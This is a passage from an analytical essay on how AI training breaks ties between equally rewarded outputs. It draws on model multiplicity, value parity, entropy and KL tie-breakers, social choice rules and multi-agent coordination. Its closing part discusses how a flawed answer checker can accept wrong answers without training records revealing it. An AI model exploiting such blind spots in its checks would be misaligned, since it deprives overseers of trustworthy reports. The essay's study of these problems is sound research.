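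Another version of the objection is that nobody has a right to one model over an equally accurate one. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) attributes this argument to the legal scholar Pauline Kim. A rejected job applicant can't complain that a different model would have accepted them, because there was never a single correct model. But Kim uses the argument to defend employers who deliberately choose, among equally accurate models, the one that disadvantages protected groups least. The argument shows that developers are free to choose among tied models, and some of those choices can still be better than others.

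### What the reward leaves out

The objection assumes that the objective includes everything that matters. Suppose a twelve-year-old asks for a proof of the formula. The pupil can follow the pairing argument but has never heard of induction. The checker gives both proofs a reward of 1, but only the pairing proof is useful to this pupil.

A developer could remove this tie by adding clarity to the reward, but no reward covers everything. Considerations that the reward omits matter more at a tie than elsewhere. If the pairing proof were wrong more often, a developer would have to weigh clarity against accuracy. When both proofs are correct, choosing the clearer one doesn't reduce accuracy, so even a slight reason to prefer it is enough.

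Omissions like this are common in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. To detect this, they trained models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, then ran stress tests on behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

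The important result in such a test is the variation between models. Some failures come from the data. An earlier study found that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helps any model classify those training images, so we would expect every model trained on them to share the fault. If only some of the models fail a stress test, the training data allowed a better model, and training produced the worse ones by chance. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

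### People outside the game

Outcomes that are equally good for the players may not be equally good for everyone else. Suppose two hospital robots each earn 1 if they meet at the same door to hand over supplies, and 0 if they go to different doors. Meeting at the north door and meeting at the south door are equilibria that are equally good and equally safe for the robots. But patients sleep beside the north door. The robots' starting policies could decide whether those patients get any rest, even though neither robot's reward depends on it.

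Models with the same total score can also affect individual people differently. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and two models each classify 950 of them correctly. The first wrongly rejects Ana and accepts Ben, while the second wrongly rejects Ben and accepts Ana. They agree on everyone else. The two errors count equally toward accuracy, but which one occurs matters to Ana and Ben. Black and colleagues use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models differ in their predictions or in how they reach them.

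Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity can increase as accuracy improves, because developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to random choices in training. Higher accuracy does lower the maximum possible disagreement. Two models that are each 95% accurate on a yes-or-no question can disagree on at most 10% of cases, and two that are 99% accurate on at most 2%. Black and colleagues agree that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but they argue that real models are still far from that limit.

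The variation can affect a large share of people. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites an experiment in which models' risk scores varied by more than 10% for between 82% and 100% of cases across three datasets. Fewer decisions than scores would change, because a lender that rejects everyone with a risk above 50%, for example, would treat scores of 20% and 30% alike. The choice of model decides the outcome in cases near the cutoff.

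Models that agree on every decision can still differ in ways people care about. Black and colleagues describe two credit models with identical predictions, one of which bases its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A rejected applicant could reasonably object to the first model even though the second would also have rejected them.

### One choice copied many times

Suppose 10% of the equally accurate models would reject an applicant, who applies to five lenders. If each lender independently picks one of these models at random, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model, picked at random, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of rejections is 0.5 in both cases.

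In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) warn that arbitrariness can look inconsequential on average and still be severe for individuals. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that some arbitrariness in hiring may be acceptable, or even useful, because applicants can try other companies with different models, but that it is more serious where people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere.

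Black and colleagues report that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue arbitrariness is a problem only when the same algorithm, or similar ones, exclude a person everywhere. On this view, the wrong is the exclusion, which a carefully justified model could also cause if every lender used it, and which a mix of arbitrary models might avoid. Black and colleagues disagree, pointing to US consumer-credit laws that seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions even when a borrower can go to another lender. The two sides differ over a single lender's arbitrary choice, but both would object if every lender made the same one.

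A widely used language model can repeat one choice for many users in the same way. Suppose a town has two equally good restaurants, and 10,000 visitors ask where to eat. If each visitor asked a different person who chose at random, each restaurant would get about 5,000 recommendations. If they all asked a model that always recommends the same restaurant, the other would get none. Visitors would eat equally well in both cases, so the two would tie under a reward based on visitor satisfaction.

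Training produced this kind of model in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2, but the mathematics models that Yu and colleagues trained lost much less variety. Neither study measured effects on people, so how much harm copied choices cause in conversation remains unknown.

### Equal, unknown, incomparable or on a par

So far, the options have tied because the objective left out a difference between them. A tie can also mislead when the objective includes every relevant consideration, because two options can have the same score without being equally good.

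Suppose someone asks a language model whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher, and the reward model gives the same score to recommending either. The careers might be exactly equal in value. One might be better without anyone knowing which. They might be incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a fourth possibility, that they are on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

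*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) begins with the small-improvement argument. Suppose that, after careful thought, neither a legal career nor a philosophical one seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but it needn't make it better than the philosophical career. If the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so if the raise doesn't do that, they weren't equal.

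Perhaps one career was better and the chooser couldn't tell. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing.

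To show that such options can still be compared, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that one small change of this kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

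### What a single score does to these cases

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an objective that scores each option with a single number cannot represent parity. Let r be the reward, L the legal career, L⁺ the improved version and P the philosophical career. If r(L) = r(P) and r(L⁺) > r(L), then r(L⁺) > r(P). The extra $1,000 is then enough to rank the legal career above the philosophical one, contrary to the small-improvement argument.

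A weak KL anchor then magnifies the difference, as it does with near-ties between proofs. If the base model recommends the two careers equally often and the extra salary raises the reward for recommending law by 0.005, the best policy at β = 0.001 recommends law 99.3% of the time.

| What an equal score may record | Would a small improvement settle the choice? | What the tie-breaker does |
|---|---|---|
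| Equality | Yes | Picks between equally good options |
| Ignorance | Not necessarily | Guesses, when more information might help |
| Incomparability | Not necessarily | Picks where no comparison supports either option |
| Parity | Not necessarily | Picks between options with different merits |

Goodman concludes that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve, but the argument supports a narrower claim about objectives that use a single number. A program could score each career separately for income and for intellectual interest, and call one better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. If law scores (3, 1) and philosophy scores (1, 3), neither is better, and raising law's income score to 3.1 doesn't change that. This method reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument, although it can't distinguish parity from incomparability. The program would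 also still need some way to choose.

In Chang's view, a person choosing between options on a par, such as careers in law and philosophy, can commit to one and thereby create a new reason for choosing it. If so, a model that always recommends law may take over a decision that the user could have made. Explaining the merits of both careers leaves the decision with the user.

### The case against parity

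Many philosophers think the examples can be explained without a fourth relation. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome compares "better than" with "redder than". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and a bluish purple is definitely not, but some colours in between are borderline cases. Making a borderline colour slightly redder may leave it borderline. Similarly, it could be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the philosophical one, both before and after the raise. *The small improvement argument* (2008) likewise objects that the small improvement argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

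The series of sculptors is open to a similar suspicion, because many harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion. Removing one hair never seems to make a person bald, but removing enough of them does. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but denies that the argument depends on vagueness. In *Hard Choices*, Chang adds that if it were merely indeterminate which option was better, it would always be rational to choose arbitrarily, which doesn't explain why such choices are hard. This won't persuade someone who already thinks a coin flip may settle a hard choice.

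The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes other critics who think that the options are always comparable and we lack the knowledge to rank them, or that the logic of words like "better" rules out gaps. It notes that many philosophers have offered counterexamples to a central principle in Broome's earlier argument. The dispute is unresolved, but on all of these views, people can be unable to rank two options that aren't equally good, so an equal score gives a developer only weak evidence of equal value.

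This doesn't make either choice wrong. One theory of rational choice permits any option that isn't worse than another, so it would allow a tie-breaker to pick either career. But a series of permissible choices can end badly. Suppose one version of a model persuades a user to give up the improved legal career for philosophy, and the next version persuades them to return to law at the original salary. Neither switch was to a worse option, but the user ends up earning $1,000 a year less. So it can matter whether a model chooses consistently, even when either choice would be acceptable.

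### A test for normative ties

These cases suggest a test with three conditions. Breaking a tie is a normative choice, meaning one that calls for a reason, if the options differ for someone, that person could reasonably care about the difference, and the developer could have chosen otherwise.

| Tie | Does it differ for someone? | Could they reasonably care? |
|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "equals" in a proof | Barely | No |
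| Induction or pairing, read only by an automatic checker | No | No |
| Induction or pairing, for the twelve-year-old | Yes | Yes |
| The north or south door, for the patients | Yes | Yes |
| Two equally good restaurants, for their owners | Yes | Yes, if the model has many users |

The same two proofs appear twice with different answers, so applying the test requires knowing the outputs, whom the choice will affect, and how often the model will repeat it.

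The third condition is usually easy to meet in principle, since developers set the entropy bonus, the anchor, the reference policy and the random seed. In practice, they may not know that a better alternative exists. If that were always an excuse, a developer could avoid responsibility by never looking. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that US law require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using one that has discriminatory effects. A similar standard would suit the third condition. A developer would count as able to have chosen otherwise if a reasonable search, given the stakes and the cost of searching, would have found the alternative.

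Meeting all three conditions doesn't mean the developer chose wrongly. Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish arbitrary choices, made without thought or without noticing, from random ones, deliberately left to chance. A developer who never noticed that the model always names the same restaurant can't give the two owners a reason for it, whereas one who has the model pick at random can tell them that each gets an equal chance of every recommendation.

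## Which values does each tie-breaker express, and can they be defended?

An entropy bonus gives two equally good restaurants the same chance of being chosen, which is a form of impartiality. One can read the other tie-breakers as expressing values too, although developers rarely adopt them for moral reasons.

| Tie-breaker | Value | Source of this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Impartiality between options | Extends a published argument about beliefs |
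| KL anchor | Conservatism | Partly published: Ziegler and colleagues wanted protection from reward errors, but offered no moral defence |
| Risk dominance | Caution about other players | Published: Harsanyi and Selten based it on players' uncertainty about each other |
| Quantal response | More weight for whoever has more at stake | Inferred from the mathematics |

### Entropy as impartiality

The usual argument for spreading probability evenly concerns what to believe. The principle of indifference gives possibilities the same probability when no evidence favours one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces the idea to Laplace and describes the principle of maximum entropy as a generalisation of it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who championed maximum entropy, argued that we should adopt the most even distribution that fits what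 we know, since choosing any other would mean assuming information we don't have. By the same reasoning, if the reward is a developer's only basis for choosing among proofs, there is no reason for the policy to favour induction.

Not knowing which option is better may justify believing that each is equally likely to be, but it only permits a policy of choosing at random and doesn't require one. Suppose a developer thinks a proof by induction and a proof by pairing are equally likely to be the better one for a pupil. Always giving the induction proof would then help as often, on average, as choosing by coin flip. An entropy bonus therefore needs some further defence, such as fairness.

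Indifference also depends on how one divides up the options. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than six inches. But the same cubes have faces of up to one square foot, and if every face area is equally likely, only a quarter of the cubes have sides that short.

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives an example with a finite number of options. If we can only describe an object as colourful or not, maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If we instead describe whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green, seven of the eight combinations include a colour, so the probability rises to 7/8. The agent that turned right three times out of four, because more routes lay that way, had the same problem.

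Halpern and Koller reply that almost every useful rule shares entropy's dependence on the partition. They prove that if a rule ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answer however one describes the problem, it supports essentially no conclusions beyond what follows logically from the facts. They suggest that the choice of description itself carries information, and they use relative entropy (KL divergence) to build rules that give the same answer under a limited class of descriptions. A developer therefore needs to defend the list of options as much as the bonus.

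John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) suggests one way to draw up that list. Broome argues that people have a claim to a good when they are owed it, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a doctor can't satisfy both, but a lottery gives each an equal chance, which is a partial substitute for the kidney.

Broome was writing about people, not AI training, but the theory implies that a lottery should be based on the number of claimants. Suppose one person owns three of a town's four equally good restaurants, and someone else owns the fourth. An even spread over restaurants gives the first owner three quarters of the recommendations, while an even spread over owners gives half. Which is fairer depends on whether owning more restaurants strengthens a claim, which is a moral question, unlike how many ways a recommendation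 can be worded. The theory also implies that a lottery has no purpose in choosing a proof for the twelve-year-old, who may have a claim to a useful proof, because the induction proof itself has no claim to be chosen.

Randomness seems wrong where people are owed consistency. Suppose two tenants with identical leases ask a housing authority's assistant whether they may keep a dog. The rule is ambiguous, and both readings earn the same reward. If the assistant answers at random, one tenant may have to give up a dog while the other keeps one. Telling the first tenant that both had the same chance wouldn't answer the complaint that the authority treated two similar cases differently.

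A defender of lotteries can reply that the authority should draw once and apply the result to everybody. This restores consistency, but with loans it can leave the same unlucky applicants without credit anywhere. A single draw therefore suits a rule that everyone shares, and separate draws suit a scarce good that people compete for. A policy trained with an entropy bonus makes a separate draw for every response, so impartiality is a better defence of it for restaurant recommendations than for housing rules.

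### The base model as conservatism

The best argument for staying close to an earlier model is that this preserves much that the reward doesn't test, such as facts, grammar and ordinary good sense. Edmund Burke defended inherited institutions similarly, arguing that they hold more experience than any single reformer has. Anchoring to the earlier model also limits the damage from a faulty reward, though a weak anchor gives little protection because even small errors in the reward can outweigh it.

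Burke's argument applies less well to text. A custom earns some authority because people have lived with it and could have abandoned it if it failed. An answer can be common in training text merely because one group publishes more than another, or because a filter kept it. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) similarly object that a KL penalty makes the model compromise between maximizing reward and staying close to a pretrained model that nobody has aligned with anyone's values.

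In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured one such imbalance. They sampled the English training data of three open model families and used language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, the ratio was 6.3 to 1.

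They also compared the positions in the data with the models' own answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The correlation across eight policy issues was 0.88, and most base models already showed it. An anchor can therefore preserve a political leaning that no developer chose. Since the reference policy is often the supervised model, the fine-tuning data, which is more lopsided, may matter as much as the web text. The correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers, and an imbalance in documents doesn't show which side is right.

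*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which five GPT models expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to that country's values in 71% to 81% of cases, but didn't remove the Western default. Such results need some care, because models may answer very differently when researchers change the wording or replace multiple choice with free text. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence of this, though it also cites later work that found similar political biases across providers.

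The base model may still be a better guide to the range of opinion than the obvious alternatives. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 American survey. The models answered in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. The table gives the average distance between the models' distribution of answers and the survey's, for the general public and six demographic groups. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer must move along the scale.

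| | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Even split over the four options | 0.271 | 0.582 |
| Base models | 0.248 to 0.274 | 0.415 to 0.457 |
| Post-trained models | 0.372 to 0.458 | 0.573 to 0.703 |

An entropy bonus over the four options would produce the first row if all four earned the same reward. The base models were clearly closer to the American public than the post-trained models only when the scoring treated near misses as better than wild ones. Differences between demographic groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and roughly twice their real size after ordinary post-training. The study covers only economic opinion and models with up to 32 billion parameters.

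An anchor can also keep influencing a model's opinions after training on balanced data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They fine-tuned models on mixtures ranging from all one group's answers to all the other's. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed an existing leaning. But direct preference optimisation (DPO) on an even mixture left the models close to where they started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle.

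The mathematics of DPO predicts this, because its objective includes a KL anchor to the reference policy. When preferences between two answers split evenly, the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds, so the starting model breaks the tie. Liu and colleagues also found that smaller models trained on a partisan model's outputs inherited its leaning, even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions.

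*Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. Training on widely used preference datasets then changes those values very little, because the preferred and rejected responses express similar values. Datasets in which the two differed more did change the model's values. Being conservative about changing a supervised model can therefore mean deferring to whoever wrote its fine-tuning examples.

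A defender of the anchor can accept all this and correct the reference policy, since a reference with more balanced opinions gives a more balanced result. The developer could keep the earlier model's language and factual knowledge while choosing a different distribution of answers to contested questions. This answers the objection, but it abandons conservatism on those questions, so the developer needs another principle for deciding what the balance should be.

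### Risk dominance as caution

Harsanyi and Selten meant risk dominance to capture a kind of safety, so it is natural to read it as caution. A warehouse robot has a good reason to choose the boxes, the safer option, when its partner is a stranger, such as another company's robot.

The objection is that both robots get 3 instead of 4 for as long as they keep working, and nobody benefits. When one developer trains both robots, the uncertainty behind their cautious policies also comes from the training itself, because each robot learned beside a partner that was still acting almost at random. Neither robot acts that way by the end of training, but their policies are still suited to a partner that might do anything.

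That early randomness depends on how the developer lists the actions. Suppose the program treats lifting the crate from the north, east, south and west as four separate actions, and any two robots at the crate can lift it. A robot that chooses evenly among these four actions and the boxes goes to the crate 80% of the time. The crate is then worth 3.2 to its partner, more than the 3 for boxes, so training from an even start leads to the crate. The tasks and their payoffs haven't changed, so a concern for safety can't explain the difference. The robots' apparent caution came from applying a principle of indifference to one particular list of actions.

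Choosing the cautious option for the players can also be bad for other people. Suppose two companies' security agents can either share reports of new attacks or keep them private, with the same payoffs as in the example of the crate and the boxes. Risk dominance selects keeping the reports private, which leaves both companies' customers less protected.

One reply is that risk dominance suits cases where uncertainty about the other agent can't be removed. A developer who controls both agents can train them to be reliable partners, so they don't need the safer equilibrium. But if the developer controls only one agent and can't test the other, there may be good reason to choose the safer equilibrium, at least until the agents have some experience of each other. Risk dominance is therefore easier to defend for a first encounter between unfamiliar agents than for agents trained to work together,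 provided that the safe outcome doesn't shift the burden onto others.

### Quantal response as weighting by stakes

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed quantal response to describe how people play games, not how they should. The ethical reading comes from the scheduling example, in which multiplying one agent's payoffs by ten moved both agents to the day it preferred. Zhang's approximate rule shows how much influence larger payoffs bring. Let Monday and Tuesday be worth a₁ and a₂ to the first agent, and b₁ and b₂ to the second. After some rearranging, the rule selects Monday if

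(a₁ − a₂)/√(a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)/√(b₁ + b₂) > 0.

Two other rules have the same form but scale each agent's preference differently.

| Rule | First agent's contribution | Effect of multiplying its payoffs by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | a₁ − a₂ | Ten times the influence |
| Quantal response | (a₁ − a₂)/√(a₁ + a₂) | About 3.2 times the influence |
| Risk dominance | (a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂) | No change |

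A tie-breaker should give some weight to stakes. If one client would lose a week's income from the wrong day and the other would lose ten minutes, it would be callous to ignore the difference.

But developers choose the payoffs in a training run, and two developers may use different units. One could gain influence for its client by multiplying every reward by ten, even though the client cares no more about the outcome than before. No moral argument supports the square root either. It comes from a model of noisy players and falls between comparing payoffs in full and not comparing them at all.

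Economists who write about bargaining have usually taken one of two positions on whether different people's utilities can be compared. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, explain that some rules ignore the scale of each person's payoffs because their defenders think such comparisons are impossible. Adding up payoffs assumes that they are possible. Quantal response also compares utilities, but without a stated justification.

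A developer could reply by putting the payoffs on a common scale, for instance by setting each agent's best day to 1. In the scheduling game, Zhang's rule then selects Tuesday, however large the original numbers were. Rescaling stops developers from gaining influence by inflating rewards. It also assumes that getting the better day matters equally to both clients. That may be false, but the clients can at least see the assumption and dispute it.

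### What could replace silence?

When answers tie because people disagree, a developer could choose by an explicit rule for representing those people's views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two possible aims for such a rule. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers roughly match the spread of views in a population. Under Overton pluralism, a single answer covers all the reasonable perspectives. A model that can explain the case for both tea and coffee may not need to choose between them, but an agent ordering one drink does.

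Suppose 51 out of 100 people prefer tea and 49 prefer coffee. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three options, in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

In the table, the Borda count scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. A maximal lottery is a distribution over options that does at least as well as any other distribution when an option drawn from each is compared by majority vote. Bargaining solutions depend on how much each party gains compared with having no agreement. Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. For bargaining over drinks, each person gets 1 for the preferred drink and 0 for the other. For colours, the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference. Having no agreement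 is worth 0 in both cases.

| Rule | Tea or coffee | Red, green or blue |
|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of first choices | 51% tea, 49% coffee | 40% red, 60% blue |
| Follow the majority | Tea | Blue |
| Maximal lottery | Tea | Blue |
| Borda count | Tea | Red |
| Nash bargaining between the two groups | 50% each | Red |
| Nash bargaining among all individuals | 51% tea, 49% coffee | 80% red, 20% blue |
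| Egalitarian bargaining between the two groups | 50% each | 67% red, 33% blue |

Matching the spread keeps minority views from disappearing, but fewer people get the drink they prefer. The difference is very small when opinion is close to even. If the model gives each person a random draw, 50.02% get their preferred drink, compared with 51% if it always says tea. The difference is substantial with a 90 to 10 split, where the figures are 82% and 90%.

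Another difficulty with matching is that somebody has to measure the spread of human views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reference set of these views depends on who proposed them, who judged them defensible, and how those judges handled disagreement. Matching is also a poor aim for factual questions, where a model shouldn't repeat a mistake just because it is common.

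Following the majority satisfies slightly more people, but it gives everything to a side that leads by two people in a hundred. Work on preference collapse shows that training may move a model toward the majority anyway. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, all five training sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data on the questions they covered. The sequences ending with GRPO exaggerated it least, and having the model reason before answering reduced the effect.

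*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts. In the colour example, red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model puts red first even though three of the five people prefer blue to red.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think this is a mistake. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two, and adding an option that nobody ranks first shouldn't change that. But one can defend red as a compromise, because nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, which can be bland.

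The maximal lottery is most attractive when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks the colours red, blue, green; another ranks them green, red, blue; and a third ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance. The Borda scores are equal, so under ordinary reward learning, small errors in the reward could decide which colour is chosen.

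Another, more general argument for maximal lotteries concerns what Halpern and colleagues call distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a rule delivers. If people compare responses with some noise, and η measures how reliably they choose the one they value more, the lottery's distortion is at most about η/2 for large η. No rule that uses only such anonymous comparisons can do better. Ordinary reward learning without an anchor has a distortion of at least about η.

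The guarantee concerns average welfare, so it doesn't protect every group. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that ranking language models with these lotteries can favour a model that does very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. They propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over plausible changes in the preference data.

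Maximal lotteries don't eliminate ties either. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game between two policies. When preferences split 51 to 49 between tea and coffee, the strategy is unique. At exactly 50 to 50, neither drink beats the other, so every mixture of the two is a maximal lottery. If a developer trains the model through self-play with a KL anchor, the reference policy determines the mixture.

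Copies of an option raise the partition problem again. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates of a response can change the scores a reward model learns for other responses. A proposed correction weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so responses with many close neighbors count for less. But somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but even a slight difference between the copies can change the result.

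Bargaining depends on other assumptions, about who the parties are and what happens if they don't agree. If tea drinkers and coffee drinkers bargain as two groups, they split the recommendations evenly, but if all 100 people bargain as individuals, Nash's solution gives tea 51%. Now suppose that without an agreement, the base model stays in use and recommends coffee 90% of the time. Any change would make one side worse off, so bargaining leaves coffee at 90%, and a developer who treats the base model as the fallback has again let it break the tie.

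Bargaining also requires knowing how strongly people feel. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the Nash product is 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so Nash's rule breaks the tie in favour of equality. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

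These rules also suit different situations. When each user gets a separate drink, matching the spread at 51 to 49 has almost no downside, though asking the user would be better. When five people have to live with one wall, a 40% chance of red gives the two who want red nothing if another colour is drawn. A compromise colour is then easier to defend.

### When defensible rules don't fit together

If several developers each choose a reasonable rule, their agents may still fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

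| Outcome | First agent, second agent | Total | Smallest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow one coin flip (averages) | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A developer who maximises the total payoff chooses Bach, one who protects the worse-off agent chooses Stravinsky, and one who follows Nash's solution wants a coin flip. If the first agent's developer maximises the total and the second's protects the worse-off agent, the agents go to different concerts and both get 0. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Each rule is impartial in that swapping the agents' names wouldn't change its result, so we can't use impartiality to choose between them.

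The experiments used small agents in repeated matrix games and on grids where agents collect coins. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than jointly trained agents when both partners pursued the same welfare function, and much worse when the partners pursued different ones. Agents trained with one of the learning methods cooperate according to a chosen welfare function and punish a partner who betrays them. On the grid, these agents sometimes punished partners who were cooperating according to a different welfare function, because they mistook the difference for betrayal.

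Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that accept several welfare functions. If an agent finds that its partner follows a different function, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists shared no function. But an agent that accepts both the highest total and a more equal division will end up with the equal division whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so developers have an incentive to make their agents stubborn. The experiments also assume that agents know each other's rewards, which competing companies may not want to reveal.

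Developers can agree on a welfare function and still deploy agents that fail to coordinate. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a post about AI systems that different developers release separately, points out that several combinations of agents may maximise the same function. Suppose two developers of hospital robots both maximise the total reward, but one developer's robots learn to meet at the north door and the other's at the south door. Either convention maximises the reward if all the robots follow it, but a robot from one company will never meet a robot from the other.

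The post adds that agents can fail because they start from different beliefs, even if each belief is reasonable. Its example is a threat. Suppose the target would lose 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target gives in only if it thinks the chance that the other agent has committed itself to carrying out the threat is above 40%. If the threatening agent expects the target to put this chance at 60%, it will commit itself. If the target instead puts it at 20%, the target refuses and the threat is carried out, which is the worst outcome for both. If they shared an estimate, the threatening agent would know in advance whether the target would give in, and would make the threat only if it would work. A shared estimate therefore prevents the threatened harm, but extortion can still succeed.

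The post's most complete remedy is for developers to build one agent together. They could also build separate agents to a common plan, or agree only on how their agents will choose equilibria and form beliefs in the most dangerous encounters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* similarly suggests making developers more aware of the problem and helping them reach agreements, perhaps including agreements to build joint systems.

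A commenter on the post doubted that equilibria and beliefs are the right way to describe the difficulty. The commenter argued that developers who could coordinate on both could deploy one agent, so the real problem must be that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. Another commenter replied that an agent may know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate, because developers can settle far fewer questions in advance than their agents will face.

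## How can the hidden choice be audited and made on purpose?

Before developers can defend a tie-breaking rule, they need to know which rule their training run followed. They can't determine this from the settings alone, because the starting policy, chance and small details of the code also affect the result. An auditor can find out by identifying answers that tie, measuring how often the trained model gives each one, and comparing those frequencies with the ones each tie-breaking rule would produce.

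### Finding the ties

When an automatic checker supplies the reward, the auditor can sample many responses to a prompt, keep the ones that earn the full reward and group them by the differences that matter, such as the method of proof. In a game, the auditor searches for several equilibria and confirms that in each one no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy.

Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so the auditor has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. With an entropy bonus of strength α and an anchor of strength β, a reward difference of Δ changes the log-odds under the best policy by Δ/(α + β). If α is zero and β is 0.001, a difference of 0.001 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Two answers that both get 7 out of 10 from a human judge could therefore be far from tied in training. The auditor needs unrounded scores from the reward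 function that training used, and should score each answer several times if that function is noisy.

Equal reward doesn't guarantee equal quality either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) compare two training situations with the same prompts, starting model and answer checker. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Correctness affects training only through the checker, so the record of responses, rewards and gradients follows the same distribution in both. An alarm based on that record would go off equally often whether or not the checker was accepting mistakes.

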